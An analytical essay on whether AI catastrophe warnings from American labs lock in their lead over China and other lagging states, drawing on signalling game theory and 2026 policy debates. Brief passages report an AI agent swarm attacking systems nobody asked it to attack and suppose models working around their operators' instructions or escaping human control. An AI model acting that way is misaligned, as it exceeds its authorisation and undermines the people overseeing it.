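# Why countries behind in AI suspect that warnings of catastrophe protect the leaders

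## The accusation, its origin and the claims inside it

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that the leading laboratories should slow down for safety. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, responded by describing American calls for slower AI development as a move by "the front-runners to convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". The response appeared in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

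The charge is that people in the country that leads in AI warn of catastrophe and propose rules to prevent it, and that this keeps other countries behind. A catastrophe warning is a public claim that advanced AI could cause mass harm or escape human control. The accusers fear lock-in, a rule or agreement that makes the present ranking of countries hard to change. The frontier state is the country whose companies build the most capable AI systems, currently the United States. A lagging state is any country behind it, from China, which trails by months, to countries with no frontier developer at all.

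People can refuse to slow AI development without accusing those who warn of catastrophe of protecting the leaders. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy in China, rejected limits at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, saying "Development is paramount". Gao argued that regulation should make AI systems trustworthy and leave the technology free to advance, which is compatible with believing that the Americans are honest.

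### What the warnings are about, and who is ahead

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system working towards something they do not want. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) describe the worry that developers will keep adding computing power and data until they have highly capable AI, which then pursues goals out of line with human values and seriously damages human wellbeing across the world. The goals can go astray because developers train a system on examples and feedback instead of writing its goals out line by line, and they can check its behaviour only in the situations they think to test.

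In June 2026, Anthropic added a warning that within two years AI systems could design, train and improve their own successors, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. People would play a smaller part in each round of training, and the systems could improve faster than governments can respond.

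The AI frontier is the level of the most capable systems at a given time. It moves with every major release, so a country can improve its models quickly and still get no closer to it. Analysts therefore usually measure the gap by how many months ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one today.

Estimates from 2026 of how far China trails in AI range from about two months to about seven. Graylin wrote in the spring, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, that the gap had shrunk from 12–14 months to roughly two or three. In September, the Chinese commentator Hu Xijin (2026) put it at three to six months in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*. Finke (2026) assumes around seven in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, relying on an estimate by Emberson. Kyle Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April, in *Competing AI strategies for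 the US and China*, that China's top models trail "by several months or more".

Graylin and Chan disagree partly over what to count. Graylin points to Chinese models' benchmark scores, which are within a few percent of the American ones, their prices, which are about a tenth as high, and their heavy use on OpenRouter, a leaderboard of which models developers choose. Chan looks at performance in mathematics, reasoning, coding and long autonomous tasks, and finds a clear American lead. Low prices and popularity are poor evidence of capability, so Graylin's usage figures support the argument that Washington has misread the race more strongly than they support the figure of two months. Public comparisons also miss models that a company holds back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

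The gap in money is much larger. Chan compares the $53 billion that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026 alone. China may be close behind in what its models can do and still have far less money to keep up.

Most other countries have no model near the frontier, so measuring how many months behind they are would mean little. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, argues that the world outside the two big powers has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, works through four scenarios for countries in that position. A freeze would deprive China of a real chance to catch up, perhaps soon. Countries with no frontier developer have no such chance in the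 near term, and worry more that rules they did not write will decide what they may build or buy.

### The ladder

The usual image for the charge, kicking away the ladder, comes from a nineteenth-century quarrel over tariffs. In the preface to his main book, *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), the German economist Friedrich List separates "cosmopolitical" economy, which treats the world as a single trading community, from political economy, which concerns the interests of one nation. He thought Germany should abolish the tariffs between its states and adopt a common commercial policy towards foreigners until its industry could compete freely with that of more advanced nations. Britain was then recommending free trade to Germany and the United States. List replied that Britain had climbed to the top by protecting its industries and was now kicking away the ladder.

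In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), the Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang turned the phrase into a general thesis about rich and poor countries. He argued that the rich countries did not grow rich through the policies they now recommend. Most of them used tariffs and export subsidies to protect infant industries, meaning new domestic industries too weak to survive foreign competition. Britain and the United States, which most people regard as models of free trade, did so the most. In a separate article, Chang cites a study by the economic historian John Nye, which found that France's average tariff was significantly lower than Britain's throughout the first half of the nineteenth century. Until they were quite developed, the rich countries also lacked the democratic institutions, professional bureaucracies and central banks that they now treat as essential for others. Chang wanted the International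 Monetary Fund and the World Bank to change the policy conditions they attach to their money, and governments to rewrite trade rules so that poorer countries could use tariffs and subsidies more freely.

Ladder-kicking is reaching the top by some means and then pressing others not to use them. The charge that rich countries did this rests on two claims, both disputed by the trade historian Douglas Irwin. In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, a review of Chang's book, Irwin (2004) first objects that high tariffs followed by strong growth do not show that the tariffs caused the growth. The young United States had high literacy, widely distributed land, stable government and a large internal market with free trade, and might have grown in spite of its tariffs. Irwin cites Stephen Broadberry's finding that the country overtook Britain largely through rising productivity in services, not in the manufacturing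 that tariffs protected. Chang also studied only countries that succeeded, which Irwin compares to a doctor finding smokers among the long-lived without asking how many smokers died young.

Irwin also objects that nobody had really taken the ladder away. World trade rules allowed governments to promote chosen industries, many poor countries did so in the 1950s and 1960s, and many later stopped because the results disappointed them.

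If Irwin is right about the tariffs, British advice could have been self-serving and still good for Germany. That possibility matters for AI too, although there is less doubt about what produces progress there. American companies reached the frontier by training on ever more computing power, and Chan reports that a shortage of it now constrains Chinese laboratories, so a limit on computing power would withhold a means that plainly works. The doubt about whether anyone is stopping the followers applies equally to AI, since a warning does not by itself prevent a country from developing the technology.

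The trade dispute also involved no comparable danger. A German tariff threatened British exporters' sales and little else. An AI system outside human control could harm every country, including the one that built it, so a leader who asks others to hold back may have a motive besides rivalry. The analogy leaves this out when commentators apply it to AI. The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter essay *OpenAI Rushed Up the Ladder It Is Now Kicking Away*, for example, applies it to the American company OpenAI.

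### Four different claims

People who make the accusation tend to slide between claims that need quite different evidence.

One claim is that the danger is invented and that the people warning of it know this. None of the Chinese critics named so far makes this claim. Global Times grants that there are legitimate safety concerns, and the experts in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, treat the risks as real and shared. The same article relays a Reuters report in which it is the American president, Donald Trump, who likens critics of AI to "very negative forces" raising scenarios that will not happen. To refute the claim that the danger is invented, someone with no stake in the American lead would have to find it independently. If a laboratory in a country behind in AI tested its own models and found them working around their operators'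 instructions, it would be hard to keep claiming that Americans had made the problem up.

A more modest claim is that the danger is real but exaggerated. Fudan University's analysis draws on two Western critics here. Anthropic had reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The AI specialist Gary Marcus replied that this showed faster programming tools under human supervision, not a system improving itself. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, held that physical constraints and the time real-world processes take would limit any loop of self-improvement. Neither speaks for a country behind in AI, so doubt about the size of the danger need not come from rivalry.

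This dispute is about how much and how soon, so it can be tested against forecasts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train their successors without human help, at about 60% by the end of 2028. A single outcome cannot show whether a 60% forecast was right. But if this happened roughly on the schedule given in the warnings, the charge of exaggeration would fail, while repeated missed dates would strengthen it.

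A critic can also accept the danger in full but object to the remedy, arguing that it locks in the leaders' advantage. Li Yuhua argues in Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026) that a joint slowdown would rest on model testing, monitoring of computing power and third-party verification, and that existing American industry standards could become the international template for all three. Liu Dian of Fudan University told Global Times that established companies can absorb the cost of audits and compliance while later entrants struggle.

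How far this is true depends on the form of the rule. If the leader is seven months ahead and both sides slow by the same proportion, the follower stays behind for longer than it otherwise would. If the rule sets a fixed cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, the leader reaches the cap first and the follower can catch up to it, so the gap should narrow. (Finke notes that such a cap would not stop progress altogether, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models.) If the leader also denies the follower chips, the gap may widen. Parts of Amodei's plan support the critics. According to Guancha's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), he would have the democracies slow down only as far as they can while keeping their lead over China, and he wants tighter restrictions on advanced chips. The critics can therefore object to the remedy on his stated terms, without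 guessing at his motives. Their objection would not hold against a rule that let a lagging state catch up with the leader, or pass it, while everyone complied.

The remaining claim is that the warner is sincere but benefits anyway. Hu comes close to it. He says he believes Amodei wants to reduce the risk, but adds that Amodei also intends the slowdown to cage Chinese AI, so in Hu's account the benefit is an aim and not a by-product. To refute the weaker claim that the warner merely benefits, one would have to show that the remedy leaves the warner worse off than its rivals. Global Times offers decent evidence of a benefit. Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public, and a reputation for safety may help the sale. This is very weak evidence about whether Amodei believes the warning, and no evidence about whether the warning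 is true.

The four claims cannot all be true at once, since a person who has invented a danger is not sincere about it. But a danger can be real even if the remedy locks in the current ranking of countries and the warner profits, which is why proof of profit is so often mistaken for proof that the danger was invented. No American statement could refute one version of the accusation. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts hold that American calls to slow down and American refusals to do so both aim to contain China. If both positions count as confirmation, only the terms of an actual rule, or what the United States does, could count against the charge.

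### Bargaining, believing, and believing what suits

What the accuser is thinking is a separate question. Suppose the owner of an old restaurant tells the town council that the gas bottles on the new food stalls are a fire hazard, and asks it to require a costly safety licence. A stallholder replies that the owner only wants to get rid of the competition.

He may privately think her worry is fair and make the charge to lower the price of the licence. That is a strategic posture, a stated belief that the speaker does not hold, or exaggerates, to gain in bargaining. Or he may hold the belief and act on it, for instance by turning down even a free licence if she drafted the terms. That is a sincere belief, whether or not it is correct. The third possibility is a motivated belief, which he holds sincerely but formed partly because it suits him. He has never checked his own gas bottles because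 he would lose the stall if they failed, and if he puts her warning down to rivalry, he doesn't have to check them.

A cheaper licence would quieten the man who was bargaining, but not the man who believed the accusation. Motivated belief is harder to detect, because a man who has it would pass any test of honesty. It shows in uneven scrutiny, when he demands proof that the bottles leak but not that the owner is scheming.

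None of this shows what the owner wants. The stallholder may sincerely believe his charge and still be wrong, because she once lost a kitchen to a gas fire and is thinking only of that. He could also make the charge without believing it and turn out to be right, because a letter in her desk sets out a plan to clear the street. What either of them thinks has no effect on whether the bottles leak.

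The same goes for Zhang's remark about front-runners and barriers. A Chinese analyst has an interest in believing it and a state newspaper in printing it, and those interests are relevant to how the belief arose. But whether testing and audit rules would hold Chinese companies back depends on what the rules require and who pays for them.

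## Theory: what a lagging state should infer from a warning

A government that is behind in AI can rarely check an American warning, because the AI systems it is about are in American laboratories. It has to decide how much to infer from a warning whose source would gain from being believed. That question has a fairly precise answer in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

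### Why a rival's word carries little information

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without penalty, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model. A sender knows a fact that a receiver does not, and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both, but they disagree about which action would be best. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender reports no more than the broad range in which the fact lies.

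Suppose the danger of a new AI system is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and only the leader knows the value. The follower wants precautions that match the danger. The leader wants precautions 0.1 stronger than that, because they also slow a competitor. The leader would inflate any exact figure that the follower took at face value, so the follower cannot rely on exact figures. The leader can credibly report only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The follower responds to "below" with precautions of 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A leader who sees a danger of 0.2 would like precautions of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, and so has no reason to lie. If the leader wanted precautions that exceeded the danger by 0.25 or more, the follower could learn nothing from its messages.

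Talk therefore conveys less the further the two sides' interests diverge. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything when the two sides have common interests and nothing when their interests are directly opposed. AI falls somewhere between, since Washington and Beijing would both lose from an AI system outside human control, but only one of them would gain from lock-in.

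Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* argues that even costless diplomatic threats, public or private, can convey information, because a state takes a risk when it changes how others see its intentions. Something similar may hold for warnings. An American executive who says that AI could kill people gives every regulator in the world, including American ones, a reason to restrict American companies.

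A worked example shows how little a warning from an interested party should change a listener's beliefs. Before any warning, a lagging state puts the chance that the danger is real at 0.2. The estimate could be this low even without hostility, because *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers will dismiss the prospect as science fiction when they have no concrete evidence or experience of it. The state also thinks the leader would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not, since a warning would be useful to the leader either way.

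In 100 such situations, the danger would be real in 20, and the leader would warn in 18 of those. The leader would also warn in 48 of the 80 where the danger is not real. The lagging state would hear 66 warnings, 18 of them true, so a warning should raise its belief that the danger is real from 0.2 to 0.27.

Only the ratio of 0.9 to 0.6 matters. If the leader were equally likely to warn in both cases, belief would stay at 0.2. It could fall below 0.2 only if the leader were more likely to warn when there was no danger, which would be an odd assumption. Distrust of the leader therefore justifies learning little from a warning, but not concluding that the danger is false. The lagging state would learn more from silence. The leader stays silent in 34 of the 100 situations, and the danger is real in only 2 of those, so belief would drop to 0.06.

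Warnings from ten executives add little to a warning from one, because all ten would profit from being believed. A scientist in a lagging state, with no stake in the American lead, might warn as often as the executives when the danger is real, but with a probability of only 0.1 when it is not. One warning from that scientist would raise the lagging state's belief in the danger from 0.2 to 0.69.

### Costly signals

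The leader can get the same result with a costly signal, which is an act that a sincere speaker would take but an insincere one would find too expensive. Suppose the leader warns and also holds back a finished model, and an insincere leader would do both with probability only 0.1. In the 100 situations, the lagging state sees this combination 18 times when the danger is real and 8 times when it is not, so its belief that the danger is real rises to 0.69. This assumes that a leader who knows of a real danger would hold back as readily as it would warn. If it held back only half as often, the belief would reach 0.53.

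The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.1, and the theory of costly signals is largely about what could justify such a figure. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of cost. A state sinks costs when it incurs them at the outset, whatever happens later, for instance by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to be penalised only if it fails to follow through, for instance when a president makes a public promise that voters would punish breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely. Mobilisation doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it both costs money and improves the odds of winning. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) includes both effects in one model and finds that bluffing is possible.

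Fearon distinguished sinking costs from tying hands in order to explain threats, but the distinction also applies to warnings. A company that delays a finished model and loses the sales has sunk a cost. A frontier state that passes a law fining its own companies heavily for exceeding a limit on computing power has tied its hands. Those companies would owe the fine if the leader raced ahead while everyone else complied, which is the outcome lagging states fear.

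Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, used costly signals to explain how rivals can come to trust each other. The central result is that reassurance works if trustworthy states will take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a numerical version of the model. Two states each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it defects while the other cooperates. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are reversed. Either kind gets 0 if both defect, and loses 1 if it cooperates while the other defects. With these payoffs, a benign state should cooperate in a single encounter only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to be benign.

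Kydd's way round this is to have the two states deal with a smaller matter first. If that matter is trivial, a hostile state cooperates too and waits to cheat on the larger one. If it is too important, a benign state dares not take the risk. Between those limits only a benign state cooperates, and by doing so it shows what it is. For states that give each other a 20% chance of being benign, the payoffs above put the range at roughly 40% to 67% of the later stakes. A frontier state that shared a few safety test results with Beijing would risk almost nothing, so the gesture should reassure nobody. (The mechanism also works in the laboratory, though Yoder and Haynes found it weaker than Kydd predicts.)

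*Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh, 2007) summarises a study in which Kydd tested the argument on the end of the Cold War. In 1985 the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev proposed to stop nuclear tests and the deployment of intermediate-range missiles. It gave up little by making these proposals, and they barely changed American opinion. Opinion did change after Moscow accepted the American terms on those missiles, cut its conventional forces without asking for anything in return, withdrew from Afghanistan and let the revolutions in eastern Europe go ahead.

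Even when a leader makes a large sacrifice to back up its warning, the sacrifice is evidence only of what the leader believes. The worked example assumes that the leader knows whether the danger is real, but an honest leader who was mistaken would hold back a model just as firmly. A lagging state that sees real restraint should give up the claim that Americans invented the danger in bad faith, but it may still reasonably think that they exaggerate it.

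### How a frontier state could show restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, February 2026) examines how the United States might make a promise about AI believable. Adversaries may come to think that AI will give the United States overwhelming power and that it will use this power to threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call trampling. This fear is more extreme than the fear of lock-in, and it could lead them to start a preventive war. Restraint here means that the United States would not trample anyone even if it could, not that it would slow development. Promising restraint and agreeing to slow down still raise similar problems, since a lagging state that agreed to slow down while behind would have to trust the leader not to exploit its lead.

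They conclude that sunk costs are a poor signal of good intentions. Suppose Washington spent a fortune to show that it was restrained. An aggressive government would gain more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, because it would get its chance to dominate later. It would therefore match anything a restrained government was willing to pay, so other countries could not use the spending to tell the two apart. The same reasoning weakens the worked example above. If lock-in were worth 50 to an insincere leader and it lost 10 by delaying, delaying would be worthwhile, and the probability that such a leader would hold back would be far higher than 0.1.

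Tying hands is more promising because the penalty falls only on a government that breaks its word. In Patell and Guest's model, the promise holds if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from trampling, but that gain could be enormous. A country with overwhelming power might no longer care what other governments thought of it, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if they seemed to benefit. A financial penalty that looks huge today could also be trivial after years of AI-driven growth.

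A government's intentions may also change, through elections or the experience of power. Suppose the adversary would lose 20 in a preventive war and 100 if it were trampled. In the model, it then holds off only if it puts the chance that a restrained United States later turns aggressive at 20% or less. The present US government can do little to lower that estimate, even if it is sincere.

Patell and Guest also consider two kinds of cost that *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added to Fearon's. Instalment costs, like the upkeep of a foreign military base, fall due later whatever the state does, and they fail for the same reason as sunk costs. A state incurs reducible costs at once and recovers them if it keeps its promise. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its word. Patell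 and Guest think this is among the better options, although it is hard to say how many chips would be enough, and an American government with overwhelming power might take them back.

The strongest guarantee would be to make trampling impossible by building AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or refuse to help. Developers do not yet know how to make systems refuse reliably. Adversaries would also need to be sure that no secret system existed, which might mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States.

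For the nearer term, Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. No single step would be enough. Private diplomatic assurances are easy to give insincerely, but Patell and Guest think they still provide some evidence. If adversaries are certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power and wants to trample them, reassuring them may take technical breakthroughs as well as heavy policy effort. If they are unsure on both points, which Patell and Guest consider more realistic, a combination of partial measures may be enough.

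This seems right, and it applies to safety agreements too. A lagging state needs enough confidence in the leader's sincerity to make an agreement worth what the state would give up, but it does not need certainty.

### Believing a warning and accepting its remedy

Suppose a lagging state would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, and a proposed agreement would halve the chance of one. Assume for simplicity that the chance that the danger is real equals the chance of a catastrophe if nobody acts. A state that puts this chance at 0.27 expects to lose 27 without the agreement and 13.5 with it, so the agreement is worth 13.5. If the state would lose 10 from lock-in, it should sign. If it would lose 20, it should refuse even though its belief about the danger is the same, so a refusal does not show that a state disbelieves the warning.

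If lock-in meant a loss of 20, a state would sign only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 0.4. The restraint described earlier would be enough to persuade it, because it raises that belief to 0.69 and so the expected benefit of the agreement to 34.5. But if the loss were 40, even a state that took the danger this seriously would refuse. Neither refusing nor signing therefore shows what a state believes about the danger, since a leader who thought it imaginary would gladly sign an agreement that secured its lead.

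Negotiators can change how much a lagging state would lose from lock-in. Finke recommends an agreement that runs for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice. A government that would refuse a permanent limit might accept these terms without changing its view of AI.

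*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model. Two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both. The states agree about this risk and about how bad the catastrophe would be. Even so, under some conditions, which the paper calls Subversion, the frontier state pauses and the lagging state races.

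Their formulas show how this can happen. In one case, the winner takes everything, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, there is little uncertainty about the technology, and the frontier state wins 88% of the time when both states behave alike. If both pause, the lagging state has a 12% chance of winning. If it races while the frontier state pauses, its chance rises to 38%, which outweighs the added risk of catastrophe. The frontier state still has a 62% chance if it pauses while its rival races, and this serves it better than joining a dangerous race, so the two governments could choose differently even if both truly feared a catastrophe.

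The model allows each side one move and treats the damage from a catastrophe as an objective fact. Roussel and colleagues list differing beliefs among the things they left out. Their result shows that a lagging state can refuse to pause even when both sides agree about the danger, but it doesn't establish whether real states do agree.

### Governments are not single reasoners

So far this section has treated the lagging state as a single reasoner. Walsh objects that signalling models usually go wrong by making this assumption, because several bodies often have to agree before a government can change its policy, and they may differ in what they believe or want. After Gorbachev's concessions, the United States willingly agreed to restructure NATO in a way that would reassure Moscow, but it offered only small amounts of economic aid. A single reasoner who had come to trust the Soviet Union should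 have been equally generous on both. But the president and Congress agreed about political cooperation and not about aid, and the president blocked the larger sums that Democrats in Congress wanted.

Walsh keeps the signalling model to explain how beliefs change, and adds domestic politics to explain what governments then do. Hawks and doves begin with different estimates of a rival, but steady costly signals should bring their estimates together. Signals don't change who loses from a policy, though, so people who agree about the facts may still disagree about what to do. In a lagging state, the foreign ministry, the technology regulator and the AI companies might all come to accept that the danger was real, but the companies would still oppose a limit on their computing power.

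This is a good reply, but it assumes that hawks and doves treat evidence in the same way. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, found signs that costly signals push people's views further apart, because those who least need reassurance respond to it most.

A lagging state also has to decide who speaks for the frontier state. Companies issue many of the warnings, but the government decides on chip exports and treaties. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military researchers regarded the abilities of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Someone who sees American companies this way will read an executive's warning as government policy, and will give a company little credit for restraint that does not also bind the US government.

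### Five tests of the accusation

The accusation that warnings protect the leaders is also cheap talk from an interested party. Five tests can help show whether the accusation is a strategic posture, a sincere belief or a motivated belief. Because governments are divided, the tests work best on particular officials and agencies, where the evidence allows.

| Test | If posture | If sincere belief | If motivated belief |
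|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state say the same in private and at home? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it regulate the danger at home? | Possibly, even while its diplomats deny the danger | No if it thinks the danger invented; yes if it objects only to the remedy | Mainly where regulation costs little |
| Does its position change when others pay or include it? | Yes, once the offer is good enough | Not for money alone; perhaps for a real say over the terms | Often, as the belief becomes less useful |
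| Does its position change once it has caught up? | Yes | Not without new evidence | Yes, and sincerely |
| Does it bear any cost for its view? | Only what it expects to win back | Yes | Some, while the belief still suits it |

Private statements are the most informative about what officials believe when the speakers did not expect foreigners to learn of them. A diplomat who repeats the accusation to an American colleague over dinner is still bargaining, and a minister who repeats it at home may be courting patriotic voters. Internal records are better evidence, but governments often keep them closed for decades. Even complete records could not show whether officials believed the accusation because of the evidence or because it suited them, since people hold both kinds of belief honestly.

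Domestic regulation is easier to observe. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that leaders' choices at home affect their reputation abroad, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. If a government makes its own companies test for loss of control while its diplomats call loss of control an American invention, the diplomats are probably posturing. If they object only to the proposed treaty, there is no contradiction, so this test requires knowing which claim the state is making. Rules on AI may also serve other purposes, such as censorship or consumer protection. A country with no frontier developer has few domestic systems to regulate, so its lack of rules means little.

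If a state signs after being paid, its signature doesn't show whether its accusation against the leader was sincere. The state that puts the danger at 0.27 refuses when lock-in costs 20, but if someone pays it 7, the net cost falls to 13 and it signs. Its belief about the danger has not changed, and its opinion of the leader may not have either. Whether it also stops making the accusation is better evidence, because a state that was only bargaining would stop once paid, while a sincere believer may take the money and continue. Inclusion can change a sincere believer's mind for good reasons, because a state that helps to draft the rules can examine the evidence and remove the terms it feared.

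A state that objects to restrictions on principle should keep objecting when they would protect its own lead. If it drops the objection after catching up, it was probably either bargaining or believing what suited it, and its private records may show which. Motivated belief is clearest when officials say the same thing in private and in public for years, then change their minds when their interests change, without having learned anything new about the danger. That last condition is hard to establish, because a country that reaches the frontier can test frontier models itself and may find what the Americans described. Most lagging states are too far from catching up for this to be a useful test of their motives.

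A government might make a sacrifice for its accusation by turning down chips or market access offered on the condition that it drop the charge. Refusing a safety agreement is not in itself a sacrifice, since a government that thinks the danger is imaginary believes it loses nothing by refusing. This test has the same weakness that Patell and Guest found in sunk costs. A state that expects many more negotiations may give up a good deal to look stubborn in the first one. National pride can also lead a government to make sacrifices for a motivated belief, one it adopted because it was flattering.

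## Public statements: China's answer to American calls for a slowdown

Between June and September 2026, people in the American AI industry went from wanting a way to slow AI down to proposing a plan that would also hold China back. Most of the Chinese accusations that year were responses to this plan, and how fair they are depends largely on its wording.

### From an option to pause to a plan

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which contained its two-year warning about recursive self-improvement. The report relied partly on measurements by METR, which evaluates AI models, of the length of task a model can complete half the time. According to Fudan University's analysis, that length was about four minutes in March 2024 and around 12 hours for later models, doubling roughly every four months. Anthropic concluded, as quoted by Semafor, that the world would benefit from having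 "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced systems. Anthropic was asking only for the option to slow down, though Semafor and the Fudan analysts both described this as a call to do so.

Anthropic also attached conditions. A laboratory that stopped alone would achieve much less, because its competitors would carry on. Well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The Fudan analysts take this to mean that any pause would need both the United States and China.

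In July, employees of the American laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). According to Fist and Khan, more than 1,300 people from every US frontier company signed. The signers asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei, several of his co-founders and OpenAI's head of safety among the signers. The central request named no country and proposed no limit, so a lagging state had little to object to.

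The mood changed on 9 September, when Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the posts. Coxon wrote that the people building AI really do believe it could kill everyone, that this was no marketing stunt, and that executives express more fear in private than in the press. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Coxon gave up a job to attack the companies, so the posts are fairly good evidence against the idea that laboratory staff invented the danger, but they are not evidence of what their employers hope to gain from a slowdown.

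### What Amodei asked of everyone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

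In January Amodei still considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible, arguing that autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, calls the new position a reversal. In June the Fudan analysts had already found it suspicious that Amodei never signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which Elon Musk and others backed. Amodei answered in September that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. This explanation is reasonable, but an executive who had changed position for commercial reasons could have given it too.

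The plan would slow training without stopping it, and it has three steps. First, Anthropic commits immediately to giving outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei wants governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and verifiable.

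So far, only the first step is binding. Puel notes that no laboratory had previously committed to such measures without waiting for others, but also that the measures are modest. Anthropic gives up some secrecy and convenience by admitting evaluators, but delaying a model would be a much larger sacrifice.

### What Amodei asked about China

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that American companies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He wanted stronger action against distillation, which means training a model on the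 outputs of a more capable one.

He also said these measures were meant to slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period in which he expects AI to matter most in world politics. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which reprints a Global Times report, quotes the sentence. Critics who say the plan would preserve the American lead are therefore describing a purpose he stated openly.

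The lead also matters to Amodei's safety argument. He hopes that slowing down will give researchers an extra year or two to work on keeping AI systems under control. But estimates of the American lead over China range from about two months to about seven, so companies that may slow down only by the length of their lead cannot gain a full year. They would have to lengthen the lead by holding China back, or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei wants both, but holding China back makes it harder to persuade China to slow down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described this difficulty from Beijing's side in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), asking what cooperation on safety would look like with a country that is restricting China's computing power.

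Whether an American lead serves safety depends on whether Amodei is right to fear a Chinese lead. He writes that the Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are carefully avoiding, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. If he is right, a wider American lead reduces the danger for everybody outside China. Bauschard agrees that the United States should not simply stop, but thinks Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. A better model is not enough to produce drones, which also require factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control while treating China's AI as an obedient tool of the state.

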